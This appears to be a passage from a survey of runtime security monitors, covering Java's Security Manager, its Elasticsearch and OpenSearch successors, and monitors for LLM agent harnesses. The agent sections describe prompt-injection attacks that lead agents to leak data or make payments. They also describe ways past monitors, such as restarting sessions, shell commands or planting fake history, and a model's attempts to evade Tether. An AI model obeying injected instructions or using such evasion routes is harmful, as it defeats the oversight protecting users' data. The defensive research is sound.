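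Java's Security Manager was hard to use because its policy language can't allow everything except one kind of action, according to *JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), the proposal that deprecated it in Java 17. If a developer wants only to stop an application from reading files outside one directory and grants it permission to read that directory, the Security Manager rejects everything else the application does, such as writing files. The developer has to find and grant every permission the application needs.

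Stack inspection adds to the work because a library's callers also need its permissions, unless the library's author has used privileged blocks. Mullan reports that developers often gave up and granted all permissions. According to an article on DevStyleR, the required permissions depend on the internal details of an application and its libraries, so someone has to work them out again after every update.

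The maintainers had other reasons as well:

- *Threat.* Oracle had removed the browser plug-in for applets from its Java releases in 2018. Mullan also judged that the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software flaw on a 2020 industry list.
- *Speed.* Mullan calls the performance penalty often unacceptable, and gives it as the reason Java left the Security Manager off by default for programs started from the command line.
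- *Upkeep.* Mullan and Buckley, in *JEP 486*, count over 1,000 library methods that had to check permissions and over 1,200 that had to use privileged blocks.

Some methods in the second group seem unrelated to security. For example, when a program asks Java for the local time, the library reads a file of time zones. This is the same problem as font loading, and Java's maintainers had to consider it whenever they changed one of these methods.

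The evidence of low use is persuasive but informal. Mullan could name only a handful of applications and frameworks that came with policy files, including the search engine Elasticsearch and the web server Tomcat. After Java 17 started printing warnings about the Security Manager, Mullan and Buckley saw hardly any discussion of them. They also say that most applications that turned on the Security Manager granted all permissions to their code, which removed the benefit.

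This evidence doesn't include a count of users, and it comes from people who wanted to stop maintaining the feature. Tomcat, the build tool Ant and other projects later dropped their support, but Java's maintainers had already announced the feature's removal, so this is weaker evidence of low use than it would otherwise be.

From Java 18, a program could no longer install a Security Manager while running unless the user had explicitly allowed it. JEP 486 permanently disabled the Security Manager in Java 24, released in March 2025. Java now fails to start if a user tries to turn it on.

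Some developers objected to JEP 411's plan to remove Java's Security Manager. Firmstone, in *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*, defended the Security Manager on the principle of least privilege, that each piece of code should have only the permissions it needs. Mullan and Buckley accept that principle in theory, but recommend confining the whole Java process with the operating system or a container, since malicious code has many ways around checks on library calls. Confining the whole process can't give two plug-ins inside it different permissions.

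Mullan and Buckley suggest that developers who only want to intercept certain calls rewrite code as Java loads it, with an example that blocks calls to `System.exit`. Java's maintainers thus recommended a form of inlining, although for convenience rather than security. Mathieu (2024), in *JEP proposed to target JDK 24*, replied that file access would be much harder to cover this way because Java has several sets of methods for it. Naccio's and SPoX's designers had met the same difficulty.

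The history of Java's Security Manager is better evidence than any measurement of a research system that the effort of writing policies limited adoption. The Security Manager shipped to every Java user, but that wasn't enough to make it widely used when each user had to write a policy. This history doesn't isolate the effect of policy writing, though, because the Security Manager was also slow and had lost its original purpose when applets disappeared.

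The explanation for why few of the research systems reached production is partly inferred. Erlingsson and Schneider blamed SASI's impracticality on the difficulty of writing policies, and Jones and Hamlen struggled to list the methods that open files. But the systems' designers wrote almost all the published policies, and hardly anyone recorded how long a policy took to write or how many mistakes other people made when writing one.

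### Who could deploy a monitor

The remaining explanation is that Android users, S3MS's designers and website owners all had a motive to restrict other people's code, but other companies controlled the platforms it ran on.

Inlined checks did ship when one organisation had both a reason to add them and the power to do so. Google wanted web pages to run fast machine code, and it controlled Chrome. Compiler makers and operating system vendors wanted fewer successful attacks on their own products.

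This explanation fits most of the record, but it is inferred from outcomes, and motives are easy to assign afterwards. Microsoft researchers helped build both BrowserShield and ConScript, and Microsoft owned Internet Explorer, so the company had the power to deploy them. The explanation therefore has to assume that Microsoft's product teams lacked a sufficient motive, but there is no direct evidence of what they thought. They may equally have disliked the policy language or the work of maintaining it.

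The two explanations also overlap. Someone has to write the policy, so a monitor is more likely to ship when the product's owner can write one policy for all users. Elasticsearch and OpenSearch are such products, and both began inserting security checks into Java bytecode in 2025.

### Entitlements in Elasticsearch

Elasticsearch, a search engine that companies run on their own servers and extend with plug-ins, was one of the few serious users of the Security Manager. According to Elastic's *Breaking changes in 6.2*, it used the Security Manager to limit the damage from exploits in Java, other libraries and Elasticsearch itself, and to confine untrusted plug-ins. That version also prohibited production servers from using policies that granted all permissions, the shortcut that Mullan later described.

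When Java's maintainers disabled the Security Manager, Elastic wrote a replacement named Entitlements. The Elasticsearch 9.0 release notes describe the switch as permanent. At startup, Elasticsearch attaches a *Java agent* to its own process. The virtual machine allows a Java agent to modify loaded code. According to a reply in the forum thread *EntitlementBootstrap failure preventing startup*, the agent adds checks to security-sensitive methods in the running Java library.

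The design resembles Naccio's and Polymer's, which also put their checks in the library. Elastic's *Creating classic plugins* describes the policy format, which is a list of permissions for each *module*, Java's unit for packaging code. A policy for a backup plug-in might look like this:

```
com.example.backup:
  - files:
    - relative_path: "backups"
      relative_to: data
      mode: read_write
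com.example.storage.client:
  - outbound_network
```

The plug-in's own module is allowed to use one directory, and the library it uses to contact a storage service is allowed to open network connections. If the plug-in's module tries to open a connection itself, the inserted check finds no matching entitlement and raises a `NotEntitledException`. When administrators install the plug-in interactively, they see a warning about the extra permissions and must confirm them.

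In this format, permission belongs to the module that makes the sensitive call, so the plug-in doesn't need network access to use its storage library. This removes much of the work that stack inspection imposed on policy authors. It also brings back part of the confused deputy problem, because the storage library has to keep its callers from misusing it.

Elastic intends entitlements only to limit the consequences if an attacker finds a way to run code inside Elasticsearch. ldematte (2025), the contributor who made the switch permanent, calls them a "second line of defense". Elastic also warns plug-in authors that native code can get around the file and network checks. A plug-in needs a separate entitlement to load native code. This requirement blocks the easiest way around the checks but gives little protection once an administrator has approved the entitlement.

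Even Elastic's developers had trouble with the policies. Search Guard's *LDAP Authentication Broken in Elasticsearch 8.18.0* reports that one of Elastic's policy files omitted the network entitlement for a library that checks passwords against a company directory. Users could no longer log in that way, although the network and their passwords were fine. Inserting the checks can also fail. In the forum thread about startup, a user's server failed to start because the agent couldn't attach under an unusual storage configuration. A plug-in author, eereiter, learned on Elastic's forum that users can't turn Entitlements off to get around such problems.

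### The OpenSearch agent

OpenSearch began as a copy of Elasticsearch's code and faced the same deadline. *Finding Alternatives to Security Manager* (Kumar and Perkins, 2025) describes the threats from plug-ins that misuse files or the network and from vulnerable libraries inside OpenSearch. The project considered operating system controls and GraalVM, another Java runtime, before choosing a Java agent for version 3.0, released in May 2025 (OpenSearch, 2025).

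The agent uses ByteBuddy, a library for modifying bytecode, to add checks to Java's own methods. OpenSearch kept the old policy syntax, in which a grant looks like this:

```
grant codeBase "${codebase.storage-client.jar}" {
   permission java.net.SocketPermission "*:443", "connect,resolve";
};
```

It also kept a form of stack inspection. cwperks (2025), a member of the project, explains that the agent collects the protection domains of the code on the call stack and needs a marker that shows where to stop. Java's own marker, the privileged block, was due for removal, so cwperks proposed an OpenSearch version. Keeping the old policies saved effort, but cwperks noted in an earlier proposal that some had needed new grants after the switch, possibly because the agent examined more of the stack than the Security Manager had.

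A proposal for Apache Solr, another search engine, would adapt OpenSearch's agent. In an early draft, Solr would check file access, network connections, and attempts to shut down Java or start other programs. It would only log violations at first, so administrators could correct their policies before turning on enforcement. The draft rejects operating system controls as the sole replacement because they don't work the same way on every platform.

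The draft expected administrators to add permissions for modules that contact outside services. A May 2026 code submission by janhoy instead gives five such modules a wildcard network permission in the default policy. This spares administrators the work, but an attacker who controls one of those modules could connect to any server.

These systems are a late success for inlined monitoring. They insert checks into bytecode and protect production servers, and they are part of the standard product in Elasticsearch and OpenSearch. They also support the ownership explanation, since each project writes the program, the monitor and the main policy, and benefits directly if the monitor limits an attack. Both projects had years of permission lists from the Security Manager, so they didn't have to write their policies from scratch.

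They are much less of a success for policy languages. Neither format lets an author define a state variable or an event, so a policy can't make one permission depend on what the program did earlier. An Elasticsearch module with both a `files` and an `outbound_network` entitlement can read any file its policy lists and send the contents to any server.

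## Monitors built into agent harnesses

A language model only produces text. To make it act, a developer runs it inside an *agent harness*, a program that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. The developer controls this program, so they can add a monitor without depending on a browser maker or a phone company.

### The agent loop and where a check fits

A harness repeats these steps until the task is finished:

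1. It sends the model the user's request, the conversation so far, and each tool's name, description and input format.
2. The model replies with a *tool call*, a structured request such as `send_email` with a recipient and a message.
3. The harness finds the code for that tool and runs it with the model's arguments.
4. It adds the result to the conversation, and the model proposes another call or gives its final answer.

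A monitor's check belongs between steps 2 and 3. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness built around this division, in which the model proposes actions and the host application authorises them. A developer can add the check as a *hook* that the harness runs before each tool call, a *wrapper* around one tool, or *middleware* that every call passes through. A wrapper covers only its own tool, so tools added later are unchecked until someone wraps them too.

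| Inlined monitor | Monitor in a harness |
|---|---|
| target program | the language model |
| security-relevant event | a tool call |
| rewriter | the code that installs the hook or wrapper |
| security state | the record of earlier messages, calls and results |

The largest difference is that the model's output is data, which has no effect until the harness interprets it. The model therefore can't jump past a check or overwrite the monitor's variables, as hostile machine code can. It also can't hide a call behind an alias or reflection, because the harness looks up every tool by name.

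This advantage disappears if a tool runs arbitrary code, such as a shell command or a Python script. The monitor then receives one opaque event, and the code may open its own network connection or interfere with the monitor.

A tool call's meaning can also change while the call awaits approval. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, tested two versions of GitHub's tool server. If a call to create a repository doesn't specify who can see it, version 1.4 makes it private and version 1.3 makes it public. If an administrator rolls the server back to version 1.3 before the user approves the call, the user approves a private repository but gets a public one. A monitor that checks only the call's name and arguments cannot detect this. Java policies had a similar weakness when an underlying library changed.

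### Rules about one call and rules about its history

The simplest rules concern a single call. AgentSpec, a rule language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) presented in *AgentSpec*, gives each rule a trigger, optional conditions to check, and a response to enforce. This rule makes the agent ask before it pays a stranger:

```
rule @confirm_new_payee
trigger Transfer
check !is_known_payee
enforce user_inspection
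end
```

AgentSpec attaches to LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, and checks each proposed action before it runs. A rule's response can also stop the action, run a different one, or make the language model re-examine its plan. The rule is short partly because it calls `is_known_payee`, a separate routine that someone has to write correctly. A read-then-send rule would need one that searches the agent's history.

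FORGE puts the history into the policy language. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) place FORGE in the tradition of inlined reference monitors and describe its installer as an aspect weaver. The installer wraps the functions that LangChain and two other frameworks use to run tools. It also wraps two Python libraries for web requests, so a tool that contacts a website directly still triggers a check. The wrappers pass each proposed action to a separate policy engine and wait for its decision.

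FORGE records messages, tool calls and results as nodes in a graph, with an edge wherever one event may have influenced another. Policies are in Datalog, a language of logical rules that came from database research. Here is the read-then-send rule in FORGE's notation, where `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
FromFile(e) :- ToolResult(e, "read_file", _).
FromFile(e) :- Depends(e, d), FromFile(d).

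Deny(a) :- Actions(a), is_tool(a, "send_email"),
           Current(m), FromFile(m).
```

The first line marks the result of every file read. The second passes the mark to anything that depends on a marked event, however many steps later. The last rule blocks an email if `m`, the message in which the model proposed it, is marked.

If an agent reads `draft.txt` and then proposes an email, FORGE blocks the email because the file's contents were in the conversation when the model wrote the proposal, so the graph links the two. A second agent that has received nothing derived from the file can still send an email. The two-state automaton would have blocked both emails, because it records only that a read took place.

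The gain is smaller with one agent. FORGE treats each model reply as dependent on every message the model received, so after one read almost everything is marked. This can mark more than necessary, but a missing dependency edge could let a leak through.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that a forbidden action never runs as long as the wrappers intercept every relevant action and the recorded facts are accurate. The wrappers do not intercept data that a tool sends through a raw network socket. The graph can also be incomplete if a wrapped routine starts several tasks at once and one of them requests an action before FORGE has recorded the others, a race similar to those in multithreaded Java programs.

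### What blocking did to attacks and to ordinary tasks

The main threat in these tests is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. In one test, the injected instruction was to email secret merger plans to an outsider. When the only safeguard was a written instruction not to leak data, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. Under each of three FORGE configurations, it never sent them and still completed a harmless email task every time.

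AgentDojo is a harder test, made up of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with injected attacks. The table shows results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In every row, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
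| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.9 s |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 6.4 s |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.2 s |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.7 s |

The information-flow policy blocks consequential actions once the agent has read anything untrusted, which prevents most useful work. The provenance policy checks individual arguments. For example, it might allow a payment if the account number came from the user's request, even though the agent has since read a suspicious email. The agent completes nearly twice as many tasks under this policy as under the information-flow policy. But it completes more tasks with the tool filter than with either policy, and the filter stops most attacks, although it only has a model choose the permitted tools in advance.

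Some of the remaining successful attacks involved no tool call. In one attack, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE doesn't monitor. Others were attempts that FORGE had blocked but the benchmark still counted as successes. Without those, the provenance policy's attack success rate falls to 0.2 per cent.

Blocking can also help an agent finish its work. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, FORGE raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on retail tasks. When FORGE blocks an action, it returns an explanation that the model can use to correct its mistake. An ordinary program recovers from a blocked call only if its programmer anticipated the error. FORGE blocked at least one action in 68 of the 600 airline trials, and the agent still succeeded in 52 of them.

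Checking is fast compared with running a model. With 32 agents at once, the median check took 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side. The visible delays come partly from the extra model calls that follow a refusal. In the merger-plans test, the average time rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds.

### Permissions that run out

Some permissions should work only a limited number of times. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, use the example of an agent that must send the public part of a private report to Alice, once. Their language, Agenra, lets a policy require that:

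- the message body comes from `Sanitize`, a trusted routine that selects the public fields;
- the recipient is the address that a designated directory lookup returned;
- the agent makes at most one attempt to send.

Agenra allows an action only if both the user's permissions and a separate limit set by the application allow it. It deducts from a permission before the tool runs and does not restore the deduction if the tool fails. If a permission covers one email, a failed send uses it up, but the agent can't send the email twice by retrying after an unclear error. Agenra handles one call at a time to avoid races on its counters.

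Counting creates a difficulty when someone revises a policy. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of file B, and the next allows a single deletion of file A. Agenra uses the first matching permission that has any allowance left. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file:

| The agent deletes | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | both allowed | B blocked |
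| A, then A again | second deletion blocked | both allowed |

After the change, deleting A uses the first permission, and the other permission doesn't cover B. Adding a right has made one legitimate task fail and allowed a forbidden one.

Agenra can check whether a revision still permits every sequence the old policy permitted. ConSpec used the same kind of inclusion test to compare a contract with a policy. On 51 revisions that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote, Agenra's check approved all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. It took roughly a tenth of a second in their timing tests. The check doesn't establish that a revision is safe. For example, raising Alice's limit to two preserves every old sequence but also permits a second email.

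Agenra's decision code is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs about programs. The proofs don't cover the Python code that translates policies and runs tools. They also can't make up for a rule missing from the policy. The original report policy didn't require the body to come from `Sanitize`, and it would have admitted five improper messages that agents proposed in trials. A hand-written guard for the same task would have admitted none. Even the corrected policy lets an agent run `Sanitize` on an attacker's text and send Alice the result.

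In those trials, attacks made an unguarded Qwen model send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra and the hand-written guard each reduced this to zero. Qwen completed its task in only 5 of 20 attacked runs with or without a guard, so the guards didn't help it finish the work that the attacks had disrupted.

### What recorded attacks could not test

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, asked whether a general-purpose monitor could detect such attacks. They used MonPoly, an existing tool that checks sequences of events against formulas in *temporal logic*. Their five formulas covered deletion, disabling protections, payments, sending data out, and changing settings or devices. Each had this form:

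□ ∀*a*. (destructive(*a*) → ⧫ approved(*a*))

This means that whenever an action *a* is destructive, someone approved it earlier. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs instead of running agents themselves. The runs came from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of attacks built from tool calls that look harmless individually.

| Recorded runs | Share in which a formula raised an alarm |
|---|---|
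| STAC attacks | 71.8% (347 of 483) |
| successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 70.1% (1,354 of 1,931) |
| harmless AgentDojo runs | 29.3% (36 of 123) |

False alarms on nearly a third of harmless runs are too many for automatic blocking. The false alarm rate was 79.2 per cent on the banking tasks, because the agent's job there is to make payments.

These figures provide little evidence about temporal logic. AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, since the user speaks once and the agent then works alone. In these runs, "destructive without earlier approval" therefore means the same as "destructive", and a list of forbidden words would give the same alarms. None of the recordings has timestamps or structured records of how the system's state changed, so they couldn't be used to test a rule such as "consent expires after 24 hours". Kekatos and colleagues tried timed rules only on event logs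 they wrote themselves.

Formulas that used the available history did better. One raised an alarm only if a payment went to an account that hadn't appeared in earlier account records. In banking, it had a false alarm rate of 24 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the general payment formula, but detection fell from 79.2 to 70 per cent. An attacker can also write into this history. Adding one line formatted like an account record made the monitor accept 94 per cent of the payments it had flagged. Counting only answers to the agent's own lookups as account records closed this gap without reducing detection, though an attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get through.

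Replay also can't reveal what an agent would do after a refusal, which made a difference in FORGE's customer-service trials.

### Writing the rules

Listing the events is much easier for an agent harness than it was for Java, where policy authors had to search a library of thousands of methods. AgentDojo's recorded runs use only 68 distinct tools.

Someone still has to classify each tool. Kekatos and colleagues did this by searching for words in tool names, and their list for approvals included `ack`, short for "acknowledge". Those letters also occur in `invite_user_to_slack`, so the monitor counted invitations as approvals and ignored later dangerous actions in the same runs. They corrected this and a similar error before reporting their results.

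Enforcing policies for agents also requires interpreting conversation. One of the several dozen rules in FORGE's airline policy forbids booking checked bags unless the customer asked for them. Checking this rule requires recognising a request however the customer words it. Another FORGE policy uses a language model to judge whether a reply reveals private reasons for someone's absence. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this check can fail, so it gives weaker protection than a fixed rule.

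As with the earlier systems, the designers wrote the main policies and don't report how long it took. Shivakumar and colleagues compared an Agenra version of the report task with one built on parts of CaMeL, another agent security system. The Agenra version had 79 lines of code, 37 lines of declarations and 3 branches, while the CaMeL-based version had 70 lines and 13 branches. They state that this comparison measures code size, not effort, and that they haven't studied how easily developers write Agenra policies.

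Language models can draft the rules, with mixed results. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules. In the robot tests, 96 per cent of the actions its rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71 per cent of the hazards. Hand-written rules eliminated every hazardous action in those tests. For agents that run code, o1's rules caught 87 per cent of risky programs, compared with over 90 per cent for hand-written rules. In driving, o1's rules prevented traffic violations in five of eight scenarios, while hand-written rules prevented them in all eight.

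Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate the airline's written policy into Datalog five times, then tested each version on three unseen tasks. Two versions matched the hand-written policy's perfect score. The average was 89 per cent, and one version failed all five trials of one task. Most failures came from conditions the model had invented, such as requiring every customer who cancels to give a reason, when the airline required one only for travel insurance claims.

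All five versions had agreed with a language model judge on every decision in the development runs. But the same model was both translator and judge, so the same misreading could have affected both the translations and the judgments. The runs also contained only three attempted cancellations, all improper, so a rule that blocked every cancellation would have passed. A policy's author therefore needs test cases that the policy should allow as well as ones it should block.

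### When rules conflict

FORGE and Agenra both let a prohibition override a permission. If no rule applies, FORGE follows the developer's default, while Agenra blocks the call. AgentSpec's grammar has no way to rank rules or combine their responses, so a rule writer can't specify in the language what should happen if one rule prompts the user and another stops the agent.

Letting prohibitions take precedence is simpler than using Polymer's combinators, but mostly because these policies have fewer possible responses. FORGE's rules also compute history from recorded events instead of updating their own counters, so a policy can't count an action that another rule blocked, a mistake that is possible in Polymer.

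Agenra handles approvals better than Polymer. Each approval covers one call with its exact arguments, so it can't carry over to a different action, as a stored confirmation could in Polymer. Agenra uses up the approval only when every other check has passed. FORGE's language could express a similar restriction, and its retail policy ties some confirmations to a particular order. Under its airline policy, though, a customer's confirmation anywhere earlier in the conversation counts for any booking, so agreeing to change one flight can satisfy the check for changing another.

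## Mediating agents from outside their process

If an agent has a shell tool, which runs whatever command the model writes, a hook in the harness may receive only `python report.py` and nothing about what the script does. The hook also runs *in-process*, sharing memory and privileges with the harness, so code that takes over the harness can disable it. An *out-of-process* monitor has its own memory and privileges. It can run on a separate server, around the agent, or in the operating system, and its location determines what it can observe.

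### Four places outside the harness

A *gateway* is a server between an agent and its remote tools that forwards only permitted requests. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one as part of AgentCore, its platform for running agents, and made its policy controls generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the gateway sends each request to a policy engine outside the agent's code, so the check works the same way however a developer built the agent. The gateway blocks all requests by default. But AWS specifies that enforcement applies to traffic routed through the gateway, so calls to a tool on the agent's own machine can go unchecked.

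A *separate policy service* decides whether to allow actions but doesn't intercept them. Another component, such as AgentCore's gateway or FORGE's wrappers, has to report each proposed action to the service and enforce its decision. If the policy depends on history, the reports must be reliable too. According to InfoQ (2026), whoever runs Dogwood, AWS's language for history-dependent policies, must provide trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage, and strict separation between customers' histories.

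A *sandbox* confines a process to certain files and connections. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, distinguishes running the whole agent in a sandbox from running only its commands in one. The second arrangement also protects the harness and its hooks from those commands.

OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox, sends all network traffic through a proxy, which refuses a connection unless the policy lists its host, port and calling program. Kernel features restrict file access and system calls. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* warns that data could leak through any permitted address. By default, the proxy doesn't inspect individual requests to a permitted address. If an administrator turns on inspection, the proxy logs violations but still forwards the traffic until the administrator also turns on enforcement.

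*Operating-system hooks* run a check in the kernel whenever a process opens a file, starts a program or makes a connection. They cover scripts and any programs those scripts start.

| Placement | What it sees | What it cannot see | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the harness | tool names, arguments, results, conversation | what a script does after it starts | the harness and everything in its process |
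| Gateway | requests to remote tools | local commands, traffic on other routes | the gateway, its policy engine, the routing |
| Policy service | what its callers report | what they leave out | the service, its event log, its callers |
| Sandbox | the files and connections its processes request | usually the purpose of a permitted request | the kernel, the proxy |
| Operating-system hooks | system calls from the agent's processes | actions inside a remote service | the kernel, the hook program |

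### A history that the caller can restart

AgentCore's policies can refer to earlier calls, so a rule can block emails after the agent has read a customer file. The gateway groups calls by a session identifier that the caller supplies. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that limits on calls reset with each new session. A caller could likewise evade the email rule by starting a new session after reading the file, much as XNap's users could reset their download limit by restarting the program. Enforcing these rules therefore depends on the code that assigns session identifiers, which may be the harness the gateway is supposed to check.

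AWS also ends open sessions when an administrator adds or changes a history-based rule, so the engine never applies new rules to old events. This avoids some of the confusion that revisions caused in Agenra. But the replacement session starts with an empty history, while the model's conversation may still contain the customer file.

### The same rule over typed tools and shell commands

Even a complete history is of little use if its events don't describe what happened. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, demonstrate this by writing one rule in Dogwood for two sets of tools. The rule should stop an agent from uploading a file into which it has copied private data. With typed file tools, it looks roughly like this, in simplified notation and with a customer file as the private data:

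```
forbid Upload (file)
if CopyFile ("customers.csv", file) occurred in the last 24 hours
and no WriteFile (file) has occurred since
```

If the agent has only a general shell tool, the rule has to match text:

```
forbid Shell (command)
if command matches "curl*summary.txt*"
and Shell ("cp customers.csv summary.txt")
    occurred in the last 24 hours
```

The first version identifies a copy by its source and destination, so the policy's author doesn't have to predict how the agent will write the command. The second version fails if the agent writes `cat customers.csv > summary.txt`, which has the same effect. Dogwood can search the current command for a pattern, but for a past command it can only match the exact text or accept any text.

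Typed tools make a single copy easy to recognise, but Dogwood doesn't store a label on each file. If the agent copies the data to a temporary file and then to `summary.txt`, the policy author needs a second rule that links the two copies. With *m* tools that can copy data, covering chains of up to *k* copies takes *m* + *m*² + … + *m*^*k* patterns, or 120 for three tools and chains of up to four copies. A broader rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the customer data, but it would also block unrelated reports.

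AWS's Strands Box narrows the gap with its own shell, which records the files that each built-in command reads and writes. The shell keeps no such records for other programs, such as tar.

### Tether: observing a command before its changes take effect

Tether avoids interpreting command text by running the command and observing it. This would normally be too late to prevent harm, so Tether delays the effects:

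1. It runs the command over a temporary layer of the file system. The command can read existing files, but its changes go to a scratch area.
2. A tracing tool records the system calls, and a local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. A component named Isolate translates the recorded activity into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as `read`, `copy` and `uploadNet`.
4. A monitor checks these actions against the policy. Tether forwards a held request if the policy allows everything up to that point, and keeps the file changes if it allows the whole command. Otherwise, it discards them.

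Each file has a label σ, such as Public or Sensitive. The agent has a *context taint* *T*, which is the strictest label among the data it has read. Writing ⊔ for the stricter of two labels, the main rules for updating them are:

- Reading file *r* changes *T* to *T* ⊔ σ(*r*).
- Writing to file *r* changes σ(*r*) to σ(*r*) ⊔ *T*.
- Copying file *r* to file *d* gives *d* the label of *r*. (The full rule also takes account of the directory's label.)

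Suppose `customers.csv` is Sensitive, `summary.txt` starts as Public, and the policy allows only Public files to leave the machine.

| Command | Decision | Label of `summary.txt` afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| upload `summary.txt` | allowed | Public |
| copy `customers.csv` to `summary.txt` | allowed | Sensitive |
| upload `summary.txt` | denied | Sensitive |

The first and last commands are identical, so no filter that checks only the text could distinguish them. The label persists through any number of copies, so one rule replaces all of Dogwood's patterns.

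Monitoring system calls has the same problem with low-level events that SASI had. The calls don't show which data a program used, so if a process reads one file and then writes another, Isolate has to assume that data passed from the first to the second. A search through every file on the disk counts as reading every secret on it, even if the model receives only one harmless line.

### What Tether's proofs and tests cover

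Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove several properties of Tether's policy language. If one rule denies an action, adding permissive rules can't reverse the denial, and the order of the rules makes no difference. A denied action also leaves the labels unchanged, which rules out the kind of error in which a Polymer policy counted files that never opened.

They also proved that seven properties of the 24-rule policy they tested hold for runs of any length. For example, an agent that starts without Secret data can never bring any into its context, and an agent that has read sensitive or untrusted data can't gain administrator rights. A language model helped write these proofs, but Lean checked them.

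All the proofs start from the abstract actions, so they don't establish that Isolate translates system calls correctly. To test that, the researchers generated chains of file operations and carried out each one through randomly chosen shell commands and system calls. They then compared Tether's decisions and labels with the expected ones. They also had Gemini 3.8 Flash try to get past Tether on ten tasks. Gemini's success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions of Tether as the researchers fixed gaps such as untracked hard links, which give one file two names.

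The main evaluation replayed recorded runs from two collections of coding and system-administration tasks. It compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy as text | 307 of 344 | 3.5% |

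The perfect score covers only runs whose actions Tether can model. Sistla and colleagues left out runs that involved background processes or databases, although a stricter policy could block both. They also left out attacks that break no rule about data flow, such as a malicious change to source code that the agent is allowed to edit. They refined the policy by testing it on runs from the same benchmarks, so it may do worse on new tasks.

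Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from edits the task hadn't asked for to protected files, and 17 came from reading files marked secret or sensitive. An administrator might welcome some of the 50 alarms about edits.

Sistla and colleagues give no overhead figure and report only that strace, their tracing tool, slowed the experiments. The TCB includes the kernel, the tracer, the temporary file layer, the proxy, Isolate and Lean's own software. This is far more code than Anderson had in mind in his third requirement, and only a small part of it has been verified in Lean.

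### ActPlane: labels in the Linux kernel

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts labels in the kernel using eBPF, a Linux facility for loading small programs into the kernel. When a labelled process writes a file or starts another process, the file or new process gets the label too. ActPlane doesn't run commands provisionally.

One of their policies, in simplified form, requires an agent to test its code before saving a version with `git commit`:

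```
kill "git commit"
unless "go test" has succeeded
since the last change to a .go file
```

A hook in the harness can look for `git commit` in a tool call, but it misses a commit inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. ActPlane instead checks the program when it starts. A rule can block an operation in advance, kill the process afterwards, or only send the agent a message. An agent may add rules for itself but can't weaken rules loaded before it started.

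Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from real software projects and replayed 190 short runs, of which 114 broke a rule. A run that broke a rule counted as correct only if a language model judged that the agent then complied.

| System | Violations corrected (of 114) | Compliant runs left alone (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns on tool calls | 38 | 48 |
| FIDES (data labels on tool calls) | 41 | 52 |
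| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 |

ActPlane detected about the same share of violations whether it explained the rule to the agent or returned only an error. But agents complied after 97.7 per cent of detections when they received the explanation, and after 31.4 per cent when they received only the error. A kernel monitor for agents therefore needs a way to send explanations to the model, which ordinary sandboxes don't provide.

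Another test gave the agent 361 workplace tasks with harmful goals, such as stealing passwords. Without enforcement, the agent acted unsafely in 106 of them, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74 per cent). It also intervened in 16 per cent of the tasks that had been safe without it. A language model wrote each policy after reading the task description, which often named the files or commands involved. The policy writer would not have these details in advance if the harmful instruction were hidden in an email.

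ActPlane missed 28 unsafe cases, which involved harmful chat messages, harmful text in files, and changes inside other services, such as a database. ActPlane doesn't inspect file contents, and its hooks did not observe what happened inside those services.

Zheng and colleagues treat only the kernel component, the rules loaded in advance, and the kernel itself, which they assume is uncompromised, as trusted. They exclude the compiler, reasoning that its bugs would weaken only the agent's own rules. That seems too generous, since the compiler also translates the rules loaded in advance and could mistranslate one.

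### One customer file and two monitors

Suppose a user asks an agent to read `customers.csv` and email a summary to a manager. The agent has `read_file` and `send_email` tools and a shell. Company policy allows customer data to go only to company addresses.

An in-process hook could enforce this policy by checking the recipient of every email after the agent calls `read_file` on the customer file. A kernel monitor could label the file and let labelled processes connect only to the company's mail server and the model's provider. They need access to the provider because the harness sends the file's contents to the model.

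| What the agent does | In-process hook | Kernel monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the file and emails the manager | allows it | allows it |
| Follows a hidden instruction and emails an outsider | blocks it | misses it, because the mail server is the same |
| Runs a script that posts the file to another website | misses it, because it receives only the script's name | blocks the connection |
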